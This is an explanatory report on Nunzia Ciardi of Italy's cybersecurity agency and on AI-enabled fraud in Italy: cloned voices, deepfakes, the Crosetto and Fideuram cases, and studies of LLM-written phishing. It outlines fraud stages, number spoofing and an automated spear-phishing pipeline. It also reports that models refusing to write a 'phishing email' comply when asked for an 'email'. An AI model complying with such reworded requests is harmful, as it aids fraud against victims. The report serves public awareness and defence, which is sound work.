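# Nunzia Ciardi on AI-powered fraud, voice cloning and social engineering

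## Who Nunzia Ciardi is and what she has said about AI and fraud

Nunzia Ciardi has been deputy director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, ACN) since September 2021. Before that she led the Postal Police (Polizia Postale), the branch of Italy's State Police that investigates cybercrime, including online fraud. She has given speeches and interviews on cybercrime in both jobs, and some of the later ones also cover artificial intelligence.

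In AI-powered fraud, a criminal uses AI to imitate a person or an institution and deceive a victim for gain. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, can write a bank's security notice in faultless Italian, reproduce the voice of a victim's daughter or put a minister's face on a video call. The victim still has to make the payment or give up the password, but AI makes the criminal's request easier to produce and easier to believe.

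### Terms

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, data or access instead of breaking into their systems. Attackers exploit trust, urgency, fear, curiosity and habit, according to *Phishing, AI e l'arte dell'inganno* (2026), a short guide from FBK, a research foundation in Trento.

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that pose as coming from a trusted sender to obtain credentials, data or payments. In a leaflet, Italy's university ministry, MUR (2026), described a case in which a link led to a copy of an official website, where users typed in their personal and payment details. Vishing is phishing by telephone or voice message.

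Voice cloning uses AI to produce new speech in a person's voice from recordings of that person. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cloned voice is one kind of deepfake. SKPPSC's *minaccia dei deepfake* (2026), a leaflet from the Swiss crime prevention service, includes two well-known examples: a 2022 video in which President Zelensky appeared to urge Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and a 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

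In CEO fraud, also known in Italy as the *truffa del capo* (boss scam), someone posing as a company's head or senior manager orders an employee to make a payment. Italy's State Police (Polizia di Stato) reported one such fraud against a company in Verona. Officers blocked the transfer through international police channels and the Bank of Italy's Financial Intelligence Unit, and the company recovered the money before it reached accounts abroad. The police credited a prompt report and fast work by their specialists.

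One crime can fall under several of these terms. The criminals who imitated the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, by telephone in February 2025 used voice cloning to carry out vishing, and the whole scheme was social engineering. Phishing, vishing and CEO fraud are all older than generative AI and still work without it, so a general remark about online fraud, from Ciardi or anyone else, is not necessarily about AI.

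### Two bodies with different jobs

Ciardi has a law degree and more than 30 years of service. According to 5G Italy's *Nunzia Ciardi*, a conference biography, as a police officer she represented Italy in Europol's cybercrime taskforce and took part in EU/OF2CEN, a European project to design common strategies against international online fraud. According to WomenTech's *Nunzia Ciardi*, she was the first woman to lead the Postal Police, whose roughly 2,000 specialists work on cyberterrorism, financial cybercrime, hacking, child sexual abuse material and the protection of critical computer infrastructure. In 2018 she published a book for the general public, *Con lo smartphone usa la testa* ("Use your head with your smartphone").

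Ciardi's police work was mostly investigation, but it also involved defending systems, which is almost all that the agency she later joined does. In July 2018, when *Fari nella Rete* appeared in the State Police magazine *Poliziamoderna*, she directed a central service with 20 regional departments and 80 local sections. The service also ran three national centres: an online police station for the public, a centre against child abuse material and a centre for the protection of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure centre signed agreements with bodies such as the Bank of Italy, the energy company Enel and the payments firm Nexi, under which the two sides shared information about threats and traced the origin of attacks.

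The police remained responsible for fraud after Ciardi left. Polizia di Stato's *Consuntivo Polizia Postale 2022*, the force's annual account, lists financial cybercrime as one of the main areas of work. The Postal Police also has a division for online fraud, whose director, Massimo Bruno, spoke to the magazine Poliziamoderna for *Caccia ai cybertruffatori*.

The ACN, by contrast, protects the security and resilience of Italian cyberspace, tries to prevent or limit as many attacks as it can, and promotes technological autonomy (Camilloni, *Intervista a Bruno Frattasi Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza nazionale (ACN)*). It answers to the Prime Minister's Office. Its director general, Bruno Frattasi, told a parliamentary hearing in March 2024 that the national strategy has four pillars and that the ACN is responsible for the main one, the country's resilience, according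 to a summary published by the lower house (Camera dei deputati, 2025). The agency's statistics, which Ciardi went through in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ciardi (Acn): "More reports on cyber risk"* (2026), cover incidents, notifications from organisations, ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the owner pays) and DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

If a pensioner hears her grandson's cloned voice on the telephone and sends the caller €5,000, the Postal Police have a crime to investigate, but there is very little for the ACN to do because no network or server has been compromised. If the same trick persuades a hospital technician to reveal a password, and ransomware follows, the police still have a crime to investigate, but the ACN also has a reason to step in because the hospital's systems have been attacked.

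This affects how much weight her remarks on scams deserve. Ciardi ran the force that handled the cases until September 2021, so she draws on years of investigations when she describes how online criminals make money, hide and escape across borders. But she left that job more than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and before most criminals could get good generative AI. Her present agency mainly measures attacks on systems, so any figure she gave for how many Italians lose money to cloned voices would have to come from somebody else, most likely her old force.

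### Her statements, from 2021 to 2026

In the summer of 2021, near the end of her time with the police, Ciardi gave a long interview to the Italian outlet Formiche. Decode39's *Head of Italy's cyber police on the dark side of digitalisation* summarises it in English. She called the rise in cybercrime the dark side of innovation and compared information security to a horizon that keeps moving away, which people must keep chasing. Most of the interview concerned attacks on infrastructure and suppliers, but she also described a scheme closer to fraud. Her officers were slowly starting to see criminals who stole confidential documents from listed companies, leaked them to damage the company's image and speculated on its fall. These criminals make their money from how other people react to the leaked information.

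Her fullest account of why online crime grows dates from 6 May 2022, eight months into her work at the ACN, when she addressed the European Conference of Prosecutors in Palermo. Ciardi (2022), in *Nuove sfide dal ciberspazio*, reasoned from costs and benefits. A type of crime spreads when it brings in a lot of money and the offender runs little risk of being caught. Online crime meets both conditions, and she spent much of the speech on why the risk is so low:

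- Encryption and other anonymity tools hide who acted, how and from where. She borrowed a term for this, "loss of location", from a 2019 report by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation.
- Laws lag behind the technology, and police forces struggle to find, train and keep up to date the specialists they need.
- Part of the offence nearly always takes place abroad. The digital traces and the money trail lead out of the country too, into legal systems that do not match.

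She then described crime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell know-how, tools and complete, ready-to-use services to gangs, who can then commit technical crimes without having technical members.

The speech does not mention AI, but its reasoning applies readily to voice cloning. Fraudsters can buy a cloned voice ready-made, and it should raise the share of victims who pay without making the caller easier to trace. Ciardi's argument would lead one to expect criminals to adopt voice cloning quickly, but this is an inference that she did not draw in Palermo.

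She distinguished there between findings and forecasts. She cited investigative evidence that some mafia groups had for some time paid for drug shipments in virtual currency, and said that Italy's anti-mafia investigation directorate had recently confirmed the practice. Her forecast was that traditional organised crime might in time turn into a "cyber-mafia" or form lasting alliances with computer criminals, though she conceded that the big transnational mafias often seemed not to have invested heavily in cybercrime yet. Citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, she said that accounts linked to illegal activity had received the equivalent of $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2021, up from $7.8 billion the year before, and that the 2021 total was 0.15% of all cryptocurrency use.

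The part of the speech on money laundering is the most relevant to scams because it covers what happens after the victim has paid. Criminals recruit "money mules" online, people who pass funds along through their own accounts. They can also move money in cryptocurrency, where anyone can inspect the transactions but the addresses do not reveal their owners, and a user can create a new address for every payment. Ciardi argued that to identify the culprit, investigators therefore have to work quickly and countries have to exchange data quickly. The Verona company recovered its money thanks to similar speed.

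Ciardi's recorded comments on generative AI begin with an interview with the journalist Massimiliano Cannata, published in the magazine Cybersecurity Trends in 2024. She first discussed how AI helps defenders. Security systems had used it for years to spot suspicious activity in huge volumes of data, she said, and generative AI could now give an analyst a clear picture of an attack and suggest how to respond. She called the right relationship between humans and AI "augmented intelligence", in which humans keep control of the ethics and the purpose while the machine supplies speed and precision.

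She then listed what criminals and state-backed groups could do with the same technology. They could quickly find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure networks, develop malware that adapts to the defences it meets, and use surveillance and espionage systems to identify the most vulnerable supply chains. All these examples target machines or networks, and none involves phoning an employee or writing to a customer. She spoke about what AI can do or may bring about, and cited no cases, figures or investigations. Her Palermo speech contained much more casework.

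The forecast about systems has held up well. Il Giornale's *Cybersicurezza, nuovo allarme dell'Agenzia nazionale* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the ACN had issued an alert about the first attacks conducted by AI itself, and that within days it called for systems that rely on encryption to be strengthened.

In the 2024 interview, Ciardi also warned experts in her own profession not to overrate AI. She said they are prone to "automation bias", meaning that they trust an automated decision too much, assume it is free of error and overlook the weaknesses that the system cannot detect. She was talking about security analysts, but the point would apply just as well to a bank clerk whose software marks a caller's voice as genuine.

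In 2024 or early 2025, she spoke at an AI event that the news agency Adnkronos held in Rome. She discussed AI as a matter of national competitiveness and emphasized training, including retraining workers and the need for people with a background in the humanities. She described the ACN's remit as limited to certain sectors, such as the security of particular systems. She did not mention fraud in the recorded remarks.

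Ciardi gave her best-known description of cybercrime on 17 June 2025, at the presentation of Cybersecurity Seminars, a university training programme with funding from Google, at the Campidoglio, Rome's city hall. She said cybercrime is now "structured and transnational, hard to fight and highly profitable", and called for shared resilience among all advanced countries because the threat reaches every essential service from health care to transport. Prima Pagina News' *Cybersicurezza, Acn* (2025) reports her words alongside the agency's 2024 figures of 165 attacks a month and 2,734 victims, double the 2023 level. It lists ransomware as the leading threat, with small and medium-sized firms among its daily targets.

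Three parts of that description were already in the Palermo speech, where she had explained why cybercrime crosses borders, is hard to investigate and is profitable. Her tone changed with the word "structured". In 2022 she said conditions seemed to be forming for a firmer bond between organised crime and computer criminals, but in 2025 she described cybercrime as already organised. She may have meant the cybercriminal groups themselves and not the mafias, in which case the two statements are consistent. Her quoted remarks at the Campidoglio do not mention AI, and the agency's figures cover cyberattacks, with ransomware at the top, so they cannot show whether scams that use AI are increasing.

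Her public remarks in 2026 have mostly been about systems. In July she discussed incident reports with Il Sole 24 Ore and, at a Rome conference covered in Lo Castro's *Cybersicurezza, Ciardi (Acn)* (2026), called cybersecurity an enabling factor for the very existence of digital societies. In L'Opinionista's *Crescono gli attacchi informatici ma mancano i "difensori"* (2026) she named public administrations, hospitals, companies and critical infrastructure as frequent targets. A November interview with la Repubblica came closer to the manipulation of people, though for votes rather than money. According to the summary in Zazoom's *Ciardi* (2026), she warned that cyberattacks can come to influence public opinion and political consent.

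There is no known statement by Ciardi on the frauds that people now most readily associate with AI, including cloned voices, calls from fake relatives, scam messages written by AI, CEO fraud and the Crosetto case. She may well have discussed some of these on television or in a newspaper, and it would be odd if a head of the Postal Police had never spoken publicly about CEO fraud. Until such statements are found, a specific warning about cloned voices should not be attributed to her.

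Other authorities have given that warning explicitly. In Consob's *Frodi e truffe finanziarie online nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the Italian markets regulator and its European counterpart, ESMA, tell the public that criminals now use AI-generated voices and videos to imitate a person's bank adviser, friends or family. The criminals often make contact through social media, a messaging app, an email or an unexpected call that seems authentic.

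## How cloned voices and faces are used to impersonate officials and relatives

Voice-cloning frauds go through much the same stages whether the victim is a banker or a grandmother. The best-described Italian case is that of Fideuram, a private bank that lost control of about €95 million in February 2026. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts it from a Corriere della Sera investigation.

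### The stages of a voice-cloning fraud

Criminals look for someone who can move money quickly and has a reason to obey or help the person they plan to imitate. Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, met both conditions. His bank belongs to the Intesa Sanpaolo group, so he would expect to hear from the group's chief executive, Carlo Messina. Fideuram manages about €450 billion, so a request for nearly €100 million was large but not absurd.

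Criminals can get voice recordings of people with a public role from interviews, conferences and company videos, according to Il Post. A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice, according to la Repubblica's *False Crosetto, scams like this can hit anyone* (2025). Ministers and senior lawyers have hours of speech online, while a student may have posted only a few short videos. To target the student's mother, the criminals must also connect the student's voice with her mother's telephone number.

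Criminals can produce speech in a cloned voice in two ways. One is to write the words in advance, have software speak them in the copied voice, and have an accomplice play the recording during the call. This works for a short cry for help but fails when the victim asks an unexpected question. The other is live conversion, in which an accomplice talks normally and software changes the sound of the voice almost immediately. The accomplice can then hold a conversation, but still has to know what the real person would know. Fortune (2024) described the failed attempt against Ferrari as a live conversation of this sort.

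Criminals often add number spoofing to a cloned voice, so that the victim's phone shows a number other than the caller's own. In its account of a fake bank call, Polizia di Stato explained that the fraudsters call over the internet from a computer and choose which number appears. Victims who see the number they expect are less likely to question the voice.

At Fideuram, Molesini first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Messina, then a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, the head of a large law firm's Italian office, whom Molesini knew personally. Emails that appeared to come from the firm followed, with the account details. The cloned voice made a suspicious message look genuine. A La Repubblica article excerpted in Zazoom's *Dal falso Crosetto a Tria le truffa milionarie che ingannano i potenti* (2026) describes the same pattern in other frauds on powerful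 people, in which an order arrives from above and a lawyer or consultant then seems to confirm it.

Fraudsters insist on urgency and secrecy so that the victim has no time to check and doesn't ask a colleague or relative. A good script also includes an explanation for anything that looks odd. The person impersonating Messina explained the strangest part of the request, that Intesa wasn't making the payments itself, by saying that technical problems prevented it.

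Molesini told the finance director to proceed, and most of the money went to China and Hong Kong. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), a Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million after Fideuram raised the alarm, and Italian and Portuguese magistrates traced another €13 million to a bank in Portugal. At least €36 million was still missing in September 2026, and the criminals had already converted it into cryptocurrency. Molesini, who resigned in March for what the bank called personal reasons, is not under investigation.

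### The Crosetto case

In the first week of February 2025, people claiming to work for the defence ministry called many of Italy's richest business families. The targets included Giorgio Armani, Diego Della Valle of Tod's, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and Marco Tronchetti Provera, as well as the Beretta, Del Vecchio, Caltagirone and Caprotti families.

La Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, from Holland to Hong Kong* (2025) describes how the calls usually went. An official called Giovanni Montalbano contacted the company and tried to arrange an urgent conversation with the minister, Guido Crosetto. The false Crosetto then claimed that kidnappers were holding Italian journalists in the Middle East and that the state needed private money to get around bureaucratic obstacles. He said the Bank of Italy would return everything within a few days.

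The promised refund made the request much easier to accept, since the callers were asking for a short loan rather than a gift. The ransom story also gave them an obvious reason for haste and discretion. Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only a month before, and the gang is thought to have exploited her case, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*.

The details changed from call to call. Lucia Aleotti, a shareholder and director of the pharmaceutical group Menarini, said a "dottor Giovanni Montalbano" rang the company at about 5.30 on the Wednesday afternoon, claiming to call on the minister's behalf (VelvetNews, 2025). In la Repubblica's *Fake Crosetto scam, the hunt for money* (2025), the security manager of the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica said Montalbano posed as the minister's secretary. He asked senior managers to call back on a Belgian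 number, saying Crosetto was at a delicate NATO meeting.

The well-known "General Montalbano" comes from what Crosetto wrote on X, as Euronews (2025) reported. In La Repubblica's reconstruction, the official called Montalbano and the fake general are separate characters. The gang may have used the name for more than one role.

Crosetto learned of the fraud by chance when a businessman friend called him on the Tuesday to ask why Crosetto's secretary had wanted the friend's mobile number. Crosetto checked with his staff, who had made no such call. He then heard from an entrepreneur he did not know, who had spoken to the fake minister and already sent a large sum to an account the fake general had supplied. Crosetto made the story public so that nobody else would fall for it.

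Most of the calls had failed because secretaries refused to put them through. Several targets who heard the story recognised it as a scam. Corriere della Sera's *Entrepreneurs defrauded under the name of Crosetto* (2025) counted seven criminal complaints, including the minister's own. It also noted that the early warning let investigators start work while the gang was still making calls, unaware that it had been noticed.

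Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter and of the oil refiner Saras, is the only person known to have paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. "It all seemed absolutely true," he said in an interview. Investigative sources told ANSA that the callers asked him for another million euros, and the calls continued for days after he went to the police.

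On 12 February LaPresse (2025) reported that Milan prosecutors had blocked the money in the Netherlands, and Crosetto said they had blocked all of it. La Repubblica had wrongly reported that the money had moved on to Hong Kong and would be hard to recover. The confusion probably arose because the callers had given other targets an account in Hong Kong. The Corriere's early figure of €450,000 for each transfer was also wrong. By 20 February the money was on its way back to Moratti, according to ANSA, which put the total at €980,000, somewhat more than the sum of the two transfers in L'Unione Sarda's report.

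The recovery fits the point Ciardi made in Palermo about speed. Moratti complained at once, the banks cooperated, and the money had not yet reached a cryptocurrency exchange. Fideuram recovered a large part of its money in a similar way but was too late for the rest.

The two known suspects are Dutch men aged 50 and 60 who held the bank accounts. According to investigative sources in ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history*, one has a record for serious offences that could be related to drug trafficking, and the other for less serious offences. Prosecutors investigated both for criminal association aimed at aggravated fraud and for impersonation, but believed they might have been acting for others. In late February 2025 investigators were still looking for the people who planned the scheme. In its September 2026 summary of the case, Il Giornale reported that Moratti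 got nearly all his money back and mentioned no trial or conviction.

### Whether the gang cloned the minister's voice

The Crosetto case is Italy's standard example of AI voice fraud, but nobody has publicly established that the gang used AI.

Accounts of the scam came to present the use of an AI-generated voice as fact. On 9 February 2025, ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) said the callers had "allegedly" used one. Four days later, ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* dropped the "allegedly" without citing any new evidence. By May 2026, MUR was telling university staff and students as fact that criminals had reproduced Crosetto's voice with AI. Other reports were vaguer and may have been more accurate. LaPresse wrote of a "falsified" voice, and L'Unione Sarda wrote of callers who imitated the minister.

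La Repubblica's report on the early investigation makes cloning seem less likely. It said that the gang may have used software to disguise their voices, and that investigators were not putting much effort into the artificial intelligence lead. Disguising a voice hides who is speaking but does not by itself make the speaker sound like a particular minister, so somebody in the gang would have had to do an impression. That was possible, since witnesses said that at least two of the callers spoke perfect Italian.

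Later coverage also treats the case as fairly low-tech. Il Giornale described the cloned voice in the Fideuram fraud as a leap beyond earlier cases, including Moratti's. La Repubblica's September 2026 article, whose headline begins with the false Crosetto, said the Fideuram fraud had "much less technological" ancestors. These are journalists' judgements, not forensic findings, but they are hard to reconcile with the usual version of the case.

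The evidence for the number spoofing is better. According to la Repubblica, the gang routed its calls through several servers and made the ministry's number appear on victims' telephones. L'Unione Sarda reported that one of the numbers had a Rome prefix and was compatible with the ministry's. A businessman who sees such a number and hears a supposed official ask him to hold for the minister might accept a merely decent imitation. Most of the targets presumably knew Crosetto's voice mainly from television.

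The criminals who imitated the minister's voice may still have cloned it with AI. Crosetto's speeches and interviews would have supplied plenty of recordings, the technology was easy to get by 2025, and Moratti found the imitation entirely convincing.

A recording of a call or a computer seized from the gang might show how the voices were produced. The evidence ANSA described was largely statements from people who had spoken to the false minister, the false general or their supposed staff, and a witness can say that a voice was convincing but not how it was made. Even a recording might not give a quick answer. Ivano Gabrielli, the director of the Postal Police, told the force's magazine, Polizia Moderna, that no technology yet allowed investigators to distinguish, at least at first, what AI had produced from what it had not.

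The evidence for cloning at Fideuram is somewhat stronger. Molesini knew Nastasi and recognised the voice as his, and il Giornale reports that it later turned out to have been imitated with AI. But that report and Il Post's both rely on the Corriere's reconstruction, and neither explains how investigators concluded that AI was used.

### Calls from relatives in distress

The same uncertainty affects calls to families, and there it is usually greater because smaller cases attract less investigation and less press.

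In the typical call, the caller poses as a son or daughter, often in tears, who has caused an accident and needs money at once. La Repubblica reported in February 2025 that an 84-year-old woman in Treviso had handed over €30,000 after such a call from "an artificial reproduction of her daughter's voice". The article does not explain how anyone knew the voice was artificial.

In a more recent case, a woman from Polverigi, in the province of Ancona, said that her sister had received a call from a daughter studying in Genoa. The girl was crying and said she was with the carabinieri. She said she had been on a scooter with a friend and had distracted him by answering her phone, and they had hit a woman who was now in hospital in a serious condition. Then the line went dead. The family is sure that AI imitated the girl's voice, but Zazoom's *Con l'intelligenza artificiale simulano le voci per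 truffare* (2026), which carries an extract from Il Resto del Carlino, notes that the available account does not establish this.

The abrupt ending could mean that the caller played a prepared clip, which cannot answer questions. It could also mean that a young woman was sobbing into the telephone and wanted to hang up before the mother noticed that the voice was wrong. Crying distorts a voice, a telephone line removes some of its detail, and a frightened parent who hears "Mum, it's me" may believe it is their child. Criminals used this trick long before they had AI, and it is hard to tell from families' reports whether a call involved a cloned voice.

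Criminals do not always need the child's voice; an official voice and a believable number can be enough. In the summer of 2026, police in Milan arrested five people accused of posing as officers to defraud elderly people. According to il Giornale's *Banda truffava i nonni* (2026), they asked for money and jewellery to help children who had got into trouble. Italpress' *Truffe ai danni di anziani con la tecnica dello "Spoofing* (2026), apparently about the same arrests, attributes the fraud to number spoofing. If the victims had told a newspaper about a call concerning their son, some readers would probably have assumed that AI was involved.

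No one has publicly shown that criminals cloned a voice in any of these Italian family cases, though it is a reasonable suspicion in the Treviso and Ancona cases. Police rarely have a recording to examine, so a count of proven cases would almost certainly miss some, but treating every such call as an AI fraud would exaggerate how common cloning is.

### Whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

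Families often say they recognised the voice, but two studies published in 2025 suggest that people are poor at telling a cloned voice from a real one.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid asked listeners whether two recordings came from the same person. Listeners accepted an AI clone as the same speaker as its real counterpart about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they judged whether a voice was real or AI-generated, and correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

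Nadine Lavan and colleagues, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), compared real voices with clones of particular people and with artificial voices that did not copy anyone. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time, the real voices 62% and the other artificial voices 41%. The researchers did not find the hyperrealism seen in AI-generated faces, which people sometimes judge to be human more often than real faces.

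The 80% figure is more relevant to fraud. A mother who gets a call that sounds like her daughter is deciding whether the caller is her daughter, not whether the speech is synthetic, and the clones did very well at passing for a specific person.

A cloned voice may be harder or easier to detect in a real call than in the experiments. The listeners knew that they were judging voices and had nothing to lose, whereas a victim is frightened and does not expect a fake. But a parent has heard their child's voice for years and may notice a wrong word or an odd rhythm that a stranger would miss. Molesini's case shows that knowing the speaker does not always help, though one case cannot show how often it does. Voice software has improved since the researchers made their recordings, so the results probably understate the problem today.

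These findings make the families' suspicions more plausible but do not confirm them. If people often cannot tell that a voice is artificial when they hear it, they cannot reliably tell afterwards either.

### The videos of Fabio Panetta

In the summer of 2024, deepfake videos of Fabio Panetta, the governor of the Bank of Italy, circulated online and promoted investments. The bank warned the public that the videos were unauthorised and deceptive. The OECD's *Deepfake Videos Impersonate Bank of Italy Governor for Fraud*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects the Italian press coverage from early July.

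The criminals who called Moratti had to pick him out, get past his staff and keep a conversation going, whereas whoever made the Panetta videos could publish them and wait for interested people to respond. Viewers did not have to know the governor or owe him anything. His position made the videos credible, much as the Bank of Italy's name made the false Crosetto's promise of a refund credible.

A published video only has to persuade a viewer to leave personal details or make a first payment, after which ordinary fraudsters can take over by telephone or message. Viewers cannot question it, so its makers need much less from the technology than someone who imitates a minister live, and a few convincing seconds of face and voice may be enough.

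Evidence of AI is also easier to obtain from a video than from a telephone call. A call normally leaves no recording, while a video stays online where the bank, journalists and police can examine it, and Panetta could say that he had never made the statements. The damage remains unclear. The OECD entry, whose summary was generated by AI, classifies the videos as an incident because of the risk of financial and reputational harm, but it gives no number of victims or sum lost.

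The Postal Police made more progress against a similar scheme that used deepfake videos of the chief executive of the energy company ENI. Working with ENI's security staff, they found and blocked the websites and other online resources behind the adverts, and identified some of the people who turned the proceeds into usable money. The Polizia di Stato estimates that this type of fraud earns millions of euros a year.

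## How AI changes phishing and CEO fraud

Criminals can fake a written message more easily than a voice or a video, and they still rely heavily on email. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the ACN's annual report, 40% of cyberattacks in 2025 came through email. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write a phishing email in fluent Italian, tailor it to the recipient, and do the same for thousands of others.

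### What a language model adds to phishing

Phishers used to have to choose between sending one message to a huge number of people, hoping that a few would respond, and spear phishing, which takes more time because the criminal writes to a particular person and mentions their job, interests or colleagues. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) needed about 34 minutes per target to research and write such emails by hand. Their automated tool did the same work for about four cents.

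Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, built a similar system that starts with only an email address. It searches the web for the address and downloads the top five results. One language model extracts the information about the address's owner, and another condenses it into a short profile. A third chooses a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and a specially trained version of that third model writes the email. Preparing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor and cost roughly $120.

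A gang with no Italian speakers can use a model to write messages in good Italian. If the recipient replies with a question, the model can answer in the same tone within seconds, so one criminal can keep many conversations going. It is unclear how much these replies help the criminal, because most experiments stop when the recipient clicks on a link.

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with phishing, but the refusals are easy to get around. Heiding and colleagues found that most models would not write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing when asked for an "email". A good phishing email can differ from a genuine one only in the sender's intentions.

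Many people learned to spot phishing by its typos and clumsy phrasing. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models can remove these errors even for unskilled attackers. A bank notice without mistakes is therefore no longer reassuring, though one full of them is still suspicious. Good Italian doesn't prove that AI was involved either, since the criminal may speak Italian or have copied a real notice.

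Spam filters have trouble with the wording too. The commercial filter and threat-detection system at the university Czybik and colleagues were testing flagged one of their 3,949 emails.

### The phishing campaign in the ACN director general's name

In July 2025 criminals sent phishing emails in the name of the director general of Ciardi's agency, the ACN. The university ministry describes the campaign in *L'arte dell'inganno* (2026), a brochure on social engineering. The sender field showed the director general's name and official title, but the message came from a private email address. It told recipients they were suspected of a "computer crime" for viewing illegal content, and threatened a court order and legal action if they did not reply within 24 hours.

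The criminals in this campaign did not need AI to borrow an official's authority, because anyone can type a name and title into a sender field. They also did not need to research their targets, because the accusation was general enough to send to everyone. A language model may have written or polished the text, but the ministry does not mention one.

Someone who knew what the ACN does could have recognized the email as fake even if the Italian was perfect, because the agency does not prosecute people for what they look at online. The private address and 24-hour deadline also fit poorly with an Italian court case.

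The same brochure describes a WhatsApp scam from February 2026 in which good writing mattered even less. A message from a known contact asked the recipient to vote for a little girl in a dance competition. The linked page asked for a phone number and a one-time code, which let the criminals take over the recipient's WhatsApp account. They then messaged the recipient's contacts, claiming an emergency and asking for money. People trusted the messages because they came from a friend's real account.

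### How often people click on AI-written emails

Researchers have tested AI-written phishing by sending harmless versions to people and counting clicks. The table gives the results of three experiments with personalised emails.

| Study | Participants | Clicks on emails personalised by AI | Clicks on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people, recruited mainly through universities | 54%, or 56% with human corrections | 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for emails by human experts |
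| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 employees of a German university | 10.0% | 4.1% for a generic email by a person, 3.7% for a generic email by AI, 24.2% for emails personalised by a person |
| Maroni | 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano | 28.6% (8 of 28) | 3.6% for a generic email (1 of 28) |

Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, so the participants were not on the alert for phishing. The high click rates, which got a lot of attention, come from groups of only about 25 people. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient, so the equal scores do not show that AI matches an expert who researches each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same click rates.

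The German experiment was much larger and did include that comparison. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, using the same kind of public information as the AI, and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The AI reached over 3,000 people, which would have taken the researcher several weeks of full-time work.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. The personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most of the generic ones went to people the researchers had found nothing about. When the researchers sent generic emails to people with information online, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. Personalised emails still did better, but by a smaller margin. These comparison groups had only about 100 people each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

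The AI's personalised emails were less effective on people with the longest profiles. Only 6.3% of them clicked, about half the rate for everyone else who got one. With more material to draw on, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer of the details that made a message seem personal.

The Italian experiment in Maroni's master's thesis, *Artificial Scams* (2026), supports the same conclusion but is weak evidence on its own. The people who got personalised emails had signed up through a form sent to students on cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while the others came from a university mailing list and got their email about three weeks later. Maroni also found that personalisation can backfire. In a preliminary test, the system chose the right name for its target only about half the time, and during the experiment two recipients replied to point out mistakes about them.

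Fluent writing seems to matter less than personalisation. In the German experiment, the generic AI-written email did no better than the generic human-written one. Bethany and colleagues tested AI-written emails on about 9,000 university employees and found them about as effective as emails written by communications professionals. For mass mailings, AI therefore offers little to criminals who already write well, but it can help those who write badly catch up.

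In another study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants only rated emails. They gave AI-written emails an average realism score of 4.17, compared with 3.77 for real phishing samples, and were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal. This helps explain the click rates, though people may judge an email differently when they find it in their own inbox.

The experiments give good evidence that AI makes personalised phishing cheap, and weaker evidence that it writes as persuasively as a skilled person. By the reasoning about costs and profits that Ciardi set out in Palermo, the low cost may be enough to make it spread. However, the click rates don't show how many people would have gone on to lose money. The results probably understate what criminals can do now, because Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024, and Czybik and colleagues chose small ones that run on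 an attacker's own hardware.

### How CEO fraud works

Criminals who commit CEO fraud put much more work into each target, because a single payment can be worth hundreds of thousands of euros. The fraud usually goes like this:

1. **They study the company.** They find out who runs it, who can make payments and which deals or suppliers could explain a large transfer. Some of this is on company websites and social media. Criminals also break into mailboxes to gather what they need, according to the Postal Police's 2024 review in Prima Pagina News.
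2. **They choose a target and someone to impersonate.** The target can be an employee who makes payments or, like Fideuram's chairman, someone who can order them.
3. **They make contact.** An email or text message may come first, with a call to make it more convincing. If they have access to a real mailbox, they can join an existing conversation.
4. **They order the payment.** They say that it is urgent and confidential.
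5. **They move the money on.** They may also ask for another payment before anyone notices.

Police often group CEO fraud with business email compromise (BEC), in which criminals use a hacked or imitated company mailbox to divert payments. According to a guide from the Camera di Commercio di Sassari, a chamber of commerce in Sardinia, criminals insert themselves into correspondence between companies, or between managers of one company, and redirect large sums to their own accounts. A language model can help them research targets faster and copy a manager's writing style, and a cloned voice or face can convince a victim who doubts an email.

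### Three attempts to impersonate company executives

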